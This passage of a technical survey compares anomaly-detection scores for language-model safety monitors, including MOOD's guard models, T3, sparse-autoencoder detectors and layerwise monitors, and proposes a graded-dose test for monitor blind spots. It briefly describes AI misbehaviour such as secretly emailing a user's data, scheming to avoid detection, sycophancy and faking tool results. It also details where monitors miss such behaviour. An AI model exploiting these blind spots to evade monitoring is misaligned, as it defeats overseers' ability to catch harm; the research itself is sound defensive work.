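A change of units can reorder the scores of images but not those of text, because a language model gives tokens probabilities rather than densities. The average surprise per token still depends on how the text is split. A text with a total surprise of 40 has an average of 4 if split into 10 tokens and 2 if split into 20, so perplexities are comparable only between texts split by the same rules.

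The entropy argument applies unchanged to text, because a source's average surprise is its entropy plus its divergence from the model. A source that repeats one phrase has almost no entropy per token, and a source that produces tool calls has little. Their scores stay low unless the divergence is large, and it stays small because the model predicts the pattern better as more of it appears in the context.

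Copying from earlier in the text works on text from any source, much as predicting pixels from their neighbours works on unfamiliar images.

### Short anomalies in long texts

If k strange tokens with average surprise b appear in a text of N tokens whose other tokens average a, the overall average is

a + (k/N)(b − a)

The garbled string has k = 8 tokens with an average surprisal of b = 9 nats. In a text of 100 tokens where the other tokens average a = 2 nats, the string raises the overall average from 2 to 2.56 and the perplexity from 7.4 to 12.9. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens, it raises the average only to 2.03 and the perplexity to 7.6. Ordinary conversations vary by more than that, so a detector that uses only the average will miss the string.

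The same problem affects detectors that use a model's internal representations. A language model computes a list of numbers for every token, and many detectors average these lists and measure how far the result is from the average of the training texts. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate the weakness with texts of two tokens each:

| Text | First token | Second token | Average |
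|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Strange | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The two texts have the same average even though no token in the strange text is near any token in the ordinary one. AP-OOD uses weighted averages instead. It learns a set of vectors w from ordinary texts and, for each one, gives token z a weight proportional to exp(β z·w). Tokens that match w count for more, and β controls how much more. A vector near (1, 1) gives extra weight to the matching token in an ordinary text, but the strange text has no such token. When β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and with enough vectors the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

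Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model tuned to summarise BBC articles from the XSum dataset. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary texts would pass, then measured the share of strange texts that also passed, which they call the false positive rate. Averaged over four collections, this rate was 4.67% for AP-OOD and 27.84% for Deep SVDD, the best of the earlier methods they tried. It was 39.69% for the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average.

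The gain was much smaller for a model trained to translate English into French on the WMT15 dataset. The share of unfamiliar sentences missed fell only from 77.08% with perplexity to 70.37% with AP-OOD. The test sentences are short, so averaging probably hides less in them. AP-OOD also learns which directions to measure, so better averaging may not explain all of its success with summaries. But it still missed most of the unfamiliar sentences in the translation test, so something other than plain averaging must be making them hard to detect.

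Adding up the tokens' surprises instead of averaging them gives a total that mainly measures length. A strange sentence of 10 tokens with a surprise of 5 each totals 50, while an ordinary post of 300 tokens with a surprise of 2 each totals 600. Arora and colleagues used long film reviews from IMDB as ordinary text and one- or two-sentence reviews from the SST-2 dataset as strange text. The AUROC was close to 0 with the total and 0.969 with perplexity.

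### Perplexity compared with other scores

Arora and colleagues distinguish two ways text can be unfamiliar. In a background shift, the style or subject area changes but the classifier's task does not, as when a model trained to rate film reviews receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class missing from the training data, such as a new category of news. They compared the perplexity of a tuned GPT-2 with the low confidence of a classifier of similar size on 14 pairs of datasets.

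Perplexity had a higher AUROC than low confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts. With SST-2 as ordinary text and Yelp business reviews as strange text, perplexity reached 0.987, against 0.575 for low confidence. The classifier had learned which words express an opinion, and those words are much the same in both datasets. Low confidence did better on the two semantic shifts, with 0.789 against 0.602 for news and 0.888 against 0.754 for encyclopedia entries. A new topic changes relatively few tokens in an article, so perplexity may average out much of the difference.

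Perplexity stayed above 0.5 on all 14 pairs. Image models often reverse the order of two natural datasets, but the reversals in this study came from artificial changes to text, mostly added repetition.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) added distance scores to the comparison in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They used four pairs of each kind and measured Mahalanobis distances in the features of the language model RoBERTa, before and after tuning it for the classifier's task.

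| Score | Background shifts | Semantic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Low confidence | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Distance, before tuning | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Distance, after tuning | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Distances measured before tuning detect both new classes and changes of style better than perplexity does. Tuning improves detection of new classes but makes changes of style harder to detect. During tuning on film reviews, detection of longer reviews got worse as the features lost information about sentence length and word order. Chen and colleagues therefore put the distances from before and after tuning on a common scale and averaged them, which cut the share of strange texts missed by 8.13 percentage points compared with the best single method.

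With a translation or summarisation model, a monitor can also compute perplexity on the text the model writes. This measures how predictable the output is given the input, so an unfamiliar article can score low if it leads to a predictable summary. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that their summariser, also trained on BBC articles, sometimes responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

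They used the same kinds of model and the same ordinary data as Hofmann and colleagues did later, so the AUROCs of output perplexity can be compared:

| Task | Unfamiliar text | Ren, Luo and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Summaries | Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.779 |
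| Summaries | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| Translation | Law | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Translation | Medicine | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Translation | Information technology | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Translation | Film and television subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |

For summaries, the two groups agree that the score is lowest for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which resemble the training data, and higher for dialogues and stories, which don't. Ren, Luo and colleagues confirmed how closely each type of text resembles that data by counting shared word sequences. The score therefore falls below normal for slightly unfamiliar text and rises for very unfamiliar text, the opposite of the pattern with a repeated phrase.

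In one translation study, subtitles look more ordinary than the training data, but in the other they are easy to detect. The first study's model trained for 2 million steps and the second's for 100,000, with different training algorithms, and either difference might contribute to the disagreement. An engineer can't assume that a perplexity threshold tested on one translation model will work on another.

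Distances in the model's features were usually more reliable. Ren, Luo and colleagues subtracted the distance to a broad sample of web text from the distance to the training data. When they computed this score from the output, its AUROC was at least 0.958 for summaries but only 0.355 for legal translations, lower than perplexity's. Legal text shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other collection did, which may be why every score they tried worked poorly on it.

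### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Many developers take a general language model, called the base model, and fine-tune it on their own kind of text. Keeping both versions provides a likelihood ratio like the ones used for images:

score(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning makes text that resembles the fine-tuning data more probable, so that text gets a low score. It raises the probability of other text only slightly, or lowers it, so other text gets a higher score. Because both models read the same tokens, much of the effect of length and general predictability cancels out.

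*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests this mainly with Llama 2 and Mistral models. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Ordinary text | Strange text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Image captions | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
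| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | Requests of unknown types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Company emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The reversals in the first two rows resemble the most extreme ones in the image experiments, but Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute them to the shortness of the strange texts. Likelihood here is a total over all tokens, so shorter texts tend to score higher. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, would have been a harder baseline for the ratio to beat.

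The ratio did worse than likelihood alone on spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings. Both models give misspelled words low probability, so the effect cancels in the ratio but still lowers the likelihood. The ratio works best when strange text is still normal human language, which the base model predicts well.

The ratio may also raise false alarms on fixed formats, because fine-tuning can't improve a prediction much if the base model is already nearly certain. In the earlier example, suppose the ordinary answer averages 2.0 under the fine-tuned model and 2.6 under the base model, for a score of −0.6 per token. Both models predict the repeated phrase equally well, so it scores 0, and a threshold of −0.3 catches it. But a familiar tool call might average 0.6 under the fine-tuned model and 0.75 under the base model, for a score of −0.15, which is also above the threshold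 and triggers a false alarm.

Short questions caused the worst failures. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried to detect questions from other fields using models tuned for mathematics and law. The ratio for the question alone often ranked general questions as more ordinary than specialist ones. They attributed this to the questions being short and uninformative, but a lack of information should push the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. If tuning had made the models worse at predicting questions in general, longer specialist questions would accumulate higher scores, which might explain the reversal.

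They then had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer, either by itself or given the question:

| Model | Questions from another field | Question | Answer by itself | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | About encyclopedia passages | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Yes-or-no questions | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Law | About encyclopedia passages | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
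| Law | Yes-or-no questions | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law | About everyday physical tasks | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

Scoring the answer helps because a model tends to write odd answers to questions outside its field. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated the percentage of states that have them. The best score for that model is the one for the answer given the question. For the law model, the same score ranks nearly every question about everyday tasks as more ordinary than the legal questions, and an engineer with only legal questions to test on would not discover this.

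## How do anomaly scores behave when they guard language models?

A safety monitor is most valuable when it catches a failure that nobody foresaw. This ability is hard to test because developers train guard models on so much safety data that it may already include most failures a researcher could collect, and the next version's data may include the rest. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models on deliberately narrow data. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), tests those models on seven kinds of failure that the training data leaves out.

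### Seven failures missing from the training data

The guard models learn from 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to an AI assistant. A language model answered them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each answer was, which determined its label. The test sets cover these failures:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a simple cipher, and the assistant complies.
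- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a failed tool call succeeded, or that it has a tool it lacks.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly makes a call that the user didn't ask for.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters users instead of telling them the truth.
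- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers users towards actions that harm them.

A language model checked samples of the guard models' training data for these failures. It flagged under 3% of conversations for six of them and 7.8% for controlling replies, but Feng and colleagues say most of these matches were mistaken.

The combined monitors give the anomaly score the largest weight that doesn't lower recall on unsafe conversations like those in the training data, so choosing the weight requires no examples of new failures. The table shows percent recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

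| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
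| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

Adding both anomaly scores raises the published average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the first row, which isn't a new failure. Over the seven new failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The anomaly scores help more than a larger guard model does. With both scores, a monitor built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model alone.

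Nearly all of the gain comes from jailbreaks and ordinary chat. The monitors catch very little of the misbehaviour that involves tools or code. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard model catches 0.6% of the conversations with missing tools and none of the 1,998 with insecure code, so it flags both less often than it flags safe chat. Guard models of five other sizes also caught 0.0% of the conversations with insecure code.

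Part of the cause could be the drift towards a constant guess that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers. A simpler explanation is that the guard model learned from its training data that tool calls are harmless, as Feng and colleagues suggest for the missing tools.

Taking the highest score from five guard models gave a published average of 37.1%, slightly worse than using one model, because their scores were very similar. A language model prompted to rate conversations against written rules caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, the best result on that set. But it caught only 50.1% of the familiar unsafe conversations because it also rated some safe ones poorly, so the threshold had to be strict.

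More varied training data helped with some failures. A guard model that also trained on the other six failures caught 40.7% of hidden tool calls, partly because the missing-tools set is similar. When insecure code was the failure left out, this approach caught only 1.9% of it.

### Why perplexity might hide secret tool calls

Adding perplexity cuts recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%, or from about 42 of the 1,488 conversations to one or two. In one of these conversations, a user asks whether 17 is prime. The assistant emails the user's profile and conversation log to someone, then checks the number and answers correctly.

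A falling score would explain the drop, because templated text such as a tool call can have low perplexity, which could pull the combined score below the threshold. Alternatively, averaging over a long conversation may hide the few surprising tokens and leave an ordinary perplexity. Feng and colleagues favour this second explanation. In their example, the user orders a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, yet very few of the conversation's tokens have high perplexity.

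The threshold also changes when the monitor adds a second score. Suppose the guard model's scores for safe conversations follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is then 2.33, and a harmful conversation that scores 2.6 triggers an alarm. If the weighted perplexity has the same mean and spread and is unrelated to the guard model's score, the sum of the two has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the threshold rises to 3.29.

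| Perplexity of the harmful conversation | Weighted score | Sum | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below normal | −1 | 1.6 | no |
| Normal | 0 | 2.6 | no |
| Slightly high | 0.5 | 3.1 | no |
| High | 1 | 3.6 | yes |

A drop in recall doesn't show that perplexity was below normal, because the monitor misses the conversation in each of the first three rows. Mahalanobis distance raises the threshold in the same way, yet improves recall on hidden tool calls. Some of these conversations must therefore be far enough from ordinary ones to more than make up for the higher threshold.

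Results for the other models don't settle the question either, because all three explanations fit the finding that perplexity didn't raise recall on either set of tool calls for any of the six models. The published recall figures include perplexity only in combination with other scores. Separate perplexity scores for the tool-call conversations would help, because only the falling-score explanation predicts lower scores for them than for ordinary safe conversations.

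### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, a language that is almost absent from the training data. The guard model alone flags none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flags 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flags 98.4%. Adding a small amount of Swahili data removes most of these false alarms.

The distance score therefore rises sharply for an unfamiliar language, even though the same combination catches only 1.8% of insecure code. Most of what it detects here is unrelated to harm. The guard model's perfect result is also less reassuring because the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili, so a guard model that rated everything in Swahili as safe would get the same result.

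Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to see what the distance score responds to. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, and the score improved their detection only a little. Tool calls and insecure code lay further from the line, and their detection improved more in relative terms, though from very low starting points.

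The detector's choice of activations also matters. The combined monitor catches 8.5% of hidden tool calls when the detector uses activations from the last token, and 1.3% when it uses activations averaged over the whole conversation. This difference is consistent with the tendency of averages to hide short anomalies. The last token may also work better because the guard model was trained to make its safe-or-unsafe decision from that position.

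### Safe text lies in a shell

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, dispense with harmful training examples altogether. Their detector, T3, extends the Forte image detector to text and learns from about 40,000 safe prompts. It works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning:

1. Three embedding models each turn the text into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1.
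2. Around each safe text, T3 draws a ball just big enough to hold its k nearest safe neighbours. Around the new text, it draws a ball that holds its k nearest neighbours among the other texts being tested.
3. It records whether the new text is inside any safe text's ball, how many of those balls contain it, what share of the safe texts are inside its own ball, and whether there are any.
4. The three embeddings give twelve measurements. T3 compares them with the measurements of safe texts and gives unusual combinations a high score.

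The table shows results for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine. The last two columns give the share of safe texts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful texts | T3's AUROC | Flagged by T3 | Flagged by the best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% |
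| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest (safety test prompts) | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% |

*Trust The Typical* compares T3's 2.0% on OffensEval with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a guard model. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, did better than DuoGuard, at 51.7%, so T3's advantage is large but smaller than the comparison with DuoGuard suggests.

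Differences in style may account for part of T3's success. In every test, the safe texts are instructions and questions from T3's own sources, while many of the harmful ones are social media posts, so a detector could separate them by style without recognising harm. T3 does much worse on BeaverTails and XSTest, whose prompts look more like ordinary questions. It has AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the safe texts are in English. Given MOOD's results with Swahili, a test with harmless prompts in the same languages would be more convincing.

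In the same experiments, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues adapted nine older OOD detectors to text embeddings. Three of them usually ranked harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct set as more ordinary than safe prompts, with AUROCs of 0.144, 0.162 and 0.225. This may be because short, plainly worded requests are closer to the middle of the safe data than many safe prompts are. The experiments don't test this explanation or measure how strange the harmful requests are.

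Anomaly detectors can miss unusual text whose embedding lies near the mean of the safe data. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues measured how far 10,000 safe embeddings were from their mean. The distances closely matched those expected from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, so the embeddings lie in a thin shell around the mean, like the samples in the typicality example. A detector that flags only large distances will pass any text closer to the mean than the shell, even if no safe text is nearby. The Mahalanobis distance separated toxic from safe text much better than plain distance did, with an AUROC of 0.944 against 0.733, but it is also lowest at the mean and so can miss the same texts.

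Under the bell-curve model, distance to the nearest safe text doesn't help either. If every number has a standard deviation of 1, two random texts on the shell are about 45 units apart, but a text at the centre is only about 32 units from each of them. It therefore gets a lower anomaly score than the safe texts do. Real texts form clusters, which weakens the effect.

T3 should handle this case better. A text near the centre would be inside almost every safe text's ball, whereas a typical safe text is inside only about k of them. Because that measurement is rare, T3 should give the text a high score. The score should level off for texts far outside the shell. Once a text is outside every ball, two of its measurements are zero and can't fall further, and the other two must stay between 0 and 1.

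The size of the new text's own ball depends on what else is in the test batch. The ball must be large to include the neighbours of a lone strange text, but it can be tiny if the text is one of many near-copies. The same text can therefore get different scores in different batches.

### A detector that ignores rare features

The activations of a language model are hard to interpret because each number usually contributes to many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder computes the features z from the activations a as

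z = ReLU(W a + b)

and then tries to rebuild a from z. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the features, so the network learns to use only a few features at a time.

In their simpler detector, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, expand the activations into 16,384 features. With LLaMA3-8B, about 66 of these are active for an average input. The autoencoder and the detector both learn from about 206,000 safe responses, including mathematics, code and refusals of harmful requests. The detector works in four steps:

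1. It groups the safe responses into between 50 and 200 clusters, depending on the model, and averages the features in each.
2. It keeps the k features that are most often active across all the safe data, where k is between 25 and 400. It ignores the rest when scoring.
3. For a new response, it finds the cluster whose average is closest, using all 16,384 features.
4. It adds up the differences between the response and that average over the kept features only.

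Written as a formula, the score is

s(x) = Σ mⱼ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

where mⱼ is 1 for a kept feature and 0 for any other, and μⱼ is the cluster's average for feature j.

Chen, Kur and colleagues tested this detector on harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.762 to 0.937 across six language models and was higher than the Mahalanobis distance's on five of them. A classifier trained on examples of the unsafe responses scored between 0.972 and 0.993. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector's recall was between 26% and 68%.

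The formula alone implies that if a response activates only features that were never active in the safe data, its score depends only on the cluster, not on how many new features are active or how strongly. The mask drops all of these features, so every zⱼ it keeps is zero and the score is Σ mⱼ μⱼ.

The choice of cluster doesn't help. The response shares no active features with any cluster average, so its squared distance from each average is the sum of their squared lengths. The closest cluster is therefore always the one whose average has the smallest length. Every such response gets the same score, probably a low one.

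An invented example has three kept features, A, B and C, and a feature D that was never active in the safe data. The cluster for code has averages of 6, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the cluster for chat has 1, 0 and 2. The threshold is 5.

| Response | A, B, C | D | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1, 0, 3 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Odd chat | 1, 0, 9 | 0 | 7 | yes |
| Only the new feature | 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 3 | no |
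| Only the new feature, ten times stronger | 0, 0, 0 | 200 | 3 | no |

The detector catches an unusually strong familiar feature but misses an entirely new one. With a threshold of 2, it would catch both, so the fixed score doesn't always cause a miss.

It isn't clear how often real inputs come close to this case. Harmful responses activated nearly the same kept features as safe ones in the same cluster, and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them, but that comparison leaves out the ignored features. A new concept may also lack a feature of its own, since training on safe data doesn't push the autoencoder to learn one. If the concept activates no features at all, the response gets the same fixed score.

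In the tests, removing the mask that keeps only the common features lowers the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 for GPT-oss 20B and from 0.856 to 0.766 for Gemma 4 26B. For the other four models, the AUROC changes by no more than 0.014. Scoring every feature would remove the blind spot, but it would make the detector worse at catching familiar kinds of harm on GPT-oss 20B and Gemma 4 26B.

Every model also shows measured reversals, with harmful responses closer to the average than safe ones in some clusters. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe responses, the detector flags between 12% and 92% of harmless data from two unfamiliar sources, depending on the model. When this harmless data is counted as safe, the detector's AUROC drops to between 0.265 and 0.750, although adjusting the scores with a small labelled sample corrects most of this.

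A second version of the detector measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations from a chosen set of features. Its average AUROC is between 0.794 and 0.919. If none of the chosen features is active, the rebuilt activations are a constant, and the score is the distance between the real activations and that constant. This score has no fixed upper limit and rises as the activations grow, but it can fall if strange inputs shrink the activations towards the constant.

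### Counting features never seen before

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, test a score that does the opposite, counting only the active features that were never active in the trusted data. In the example above, ordinary chat and odd chat would both score 0, and the two responses with the new feature would each score 1.

The autoencoder learned from the original language model rather than from the trusted data alone, so it may have features for concepts that the trusted data lacks. It also allows only a fixed number of active features per input, so the count of new features stops rising once all the active ones are new. The count doesn't measure how strong those features are, and an unfamiliar combination of familiar features scores 0.

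The experiment uses models that answer questions correctly for a character such as Alice but follow a faulty rule for one such as Bob. For example, a model might give wrong sums when the prompt mentions Bob. The detectors learn from easy questions with Alice-like names, then try to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test that used just the two names, probably because a detector only had to respond to the absence of "Alice".

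On Llama 3.1 8B, counting new features had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 of the Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely between tasks. The count was nearly perfect on addition, at 0.998, but scored 0.498 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, so there may have been nothing to detect. But it did learn the rules for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors averaged only 0.494 and 0.528 on those tasks.

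Counting new features and measuring distance seem to detect much the same thing in these tests, as their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The test questions don't resemble the extreme case in which the two scores should differ most.

Density scores did poorly here, as they often do with images. Johnston and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on the language model's activations. On addition, the flow's probability density had an average AUROC of 0.475, no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance computed from the same flow's output reached 0.994.

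### Jumps between layers

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer changes the activations a little. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) monitor the size and direction of these changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They calibrate the monitor on 200 ordinary examples.

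For each layer, the monitor subtracts the incoming activations from the outgoing ones and computes the Mahalanobis distance, s, between this change and the average change over the ordinary examples, treating the dimensions as independent. It then puts the distances from all layers on a common scale and computes a second Mahalanobis distance over the whole list, which accounts for layers whose scores usually rise and fall together.

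Min and colleagues tested the monitor on four language models and three kinds of attack. The first is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a tampered model misbehave. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2, less than 1% of triggered attacks got past the monitor on average. On Llama 3, the average was 9.4%, or 4.2% excluding one model that misbehaved even without the trigger.

The monitor also flagged 92% to 100% of one common type of role-play jailbreak, and 62% to 100% of two other types. It caught every prompt injection that hid a text instruction in an email or a coding question. Malicious code hidden in coding questions was harder to detect on smaller models, with recall as low as 43%.

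These figures come with many false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a 10% false positive rate, but the actual rates were 12.5% to 22%. At MOOD's 1% false positive rate, recall would be no higher and probably lower. The monitor also needs ordinary examples from the setting where it will run, since general instructions don't work as calibration data for emails or coding questions.

The second distance makes the score two-sided, which should protect it against one kind of fall. Suppose a layer's score s for ordinary prompts averages 64 with a standard deviation of 8. A strange prompt whose jump matches the average has an s of 0, which is 8 standard deviations below average, so the second distance treats it as just as unusual as a score of 128. A strange prompt can still pass if its scores are ordinary in every layer. With 28 to 48 layers, that should happen less often than with a single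 score, but Min and colleagues didn't test for it.

### What happens to each score at the extreme

None of the experiments above measures how the score changes as a single harmful request is made steadily stranger. Johnston and colleagues come closest, comparing how strongly their models had learned the odd behaviour with how easily a detector found it. Stronger behaviour was generally easier to detect, but detection was poor on sentiment, where the behaviour was strong, and good on modular addition with Mistral 7B, where it was weak. These results come from different tasks, so they don't show how the score changes for a single input.

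The entries in the table are therefore mostly derived from each score's definition. "Measured" means that an experiment found the behaviour in at least one set of inputs.

| Score | Study | Behaviour on extreme inputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model's estimate of harm | Feng and colleagues | Can fall below the level of safe chat | Measured on insecure code; derived for increasing strangeness |
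| Perplexity | Feng and colleagues | Can fall on repetitive or templated text | Measured for repetition in other studies; derived for tool calls |
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | Feng and colleagues | Rises for an unfamiliar language; can fall if activations shrink | Rise measured on Swahili; fall derived |
| Plain distance from the mean embedding | Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues | Can fall inside the shell of safe text | Derived from the measured shell |
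| T3's neighbour measurements | Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues | Saturates far from safe text | Derived |
| Distance over common features | Chen, Kur and colleagues | Fixed if all active features are new; can be lower than for milder inputs | Derived |
| Autoencoder's rebuilding error | Chen, Kur and colleagues | Rises if activations grow; can fall if they shrink | Derived |
| Number of new features | Johnston and colleagues | Saturates when all active features are new | Derived |
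| Jumps between layers | Min and colleagues | Rises for unusually large or small layer scores; can dip in between | Derived |

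## How can a monitor be tested for a falling score and repaired?

An engineer can test for a falling score by making ordinary inputs steadily stranger and recording how the score changes. The inputs must get stranger in a known order, by a measure that doesn't depend on the detector, but they needn't resemble the anomalies the monitor will encounter in use.

### The graded-dose test

For a monitor that scores text, the test has five steps:

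1. Take a few hundred ordinary conversations that played no part in fitting the detector or setting its threshold.
2. Choose several ways to make them strange, such as random tokens, copies of one phrase, translation into a language missing from the training data, or an unfamiliar format.
3. Apply each one to 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text. Use the same conversations at every dose and keep their length the same.
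4. At each dose, record the median score and the share of conversations above the threshold that the monitor will use in practice.
5. Look for a peak, where the score rises and then drops.

The results below are invented. Scores are measured in standard deviations from the average for ordinary conversations, and the threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of those conversations. The scores follow a bell curve of the same width at every dose.

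| Share of text altered | Median score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 9% |
| 75% | −1.5 | 0% |
| 100% | −4.0 | 0% |

An engineer who stopped at the 25% dose would conclude that the detector works better as the text gets stranger. With 400 conversations per dose, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the drop from 57% to 9% is far too large to be due to chance. An engineer can check smaller drops by counting how many individual conversations score lower at the higher dose.

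A score that peaks and then falls as the dose rises may be correct, because a higher dose doesn't always make an input stranger. Kang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on images of a 6 rotated by increasing angles, but a 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 9. A conversation that switches language in every sentence may also be stranger than one entirely in Swahili. Before concluding that the detector is faulty, the engineer should check the order of strangeness with a second measure, such as the judgement of people who haven't seen the scores.

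Guard models need a different version of the test because they estimate harm. Replacing a harmful request with random tokens eventually removes the harm, so the score should fall. The request has to stay harmful while its form gets stranger, for example through translation or a cipher, and someone has to confirm that it still makes sense. The engineer can also surround an intact request with strange text. The extra length may lower the score on its own, so the engineer should also surround the request with the same amount of ordinary text and compare the scores.

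### Extreme inputs and separate results

Some inputs are so strange that a monitor should miss no more than a few percent of them. Such inputs suit pass-or-fail tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues use tests like this for images, and a monitor fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images in it. They suggest reporting the number of failed tests separately from any average, because missing 20% of single-colour images could be very bad in practice but would barely change an average over many kinds of image.

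For text, the extreme cases could include an empty message, one token repeated to the maximum length, a page of punctuation, random characters and a template with every field blank. The inputs in each test need some variety. Bitterwolf and colleagues' 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so a detector tends to catch either all of them or none. If a detector catches all of 400 varied inputs, its true miss rate is probably below 0.75%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range.

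Averages can hide a reversed ranking even when every test set counts equally. Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on nine test sets and 0.15 on the tenth, while another has 0.87 on all ten. Both average 0.87, but at a 1% false positive rate, an AUROC of 0.15 limits the first detector to catching at most about 15% of the anomalies in the tenth set.

*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) compares detectors on 18 combinations of image classifier, ordinary data and strange data. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught 86.1% of strange images on average. It caught all of them in one combination, but only 41.9% when a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 was given images of house numbers.

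A single test set can also hide failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the best detector on their photographs missed 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier mistook for bagels. They recommend publishing results for each class so that readers can check the kinds of input they expect.

### Thresholds on both sides

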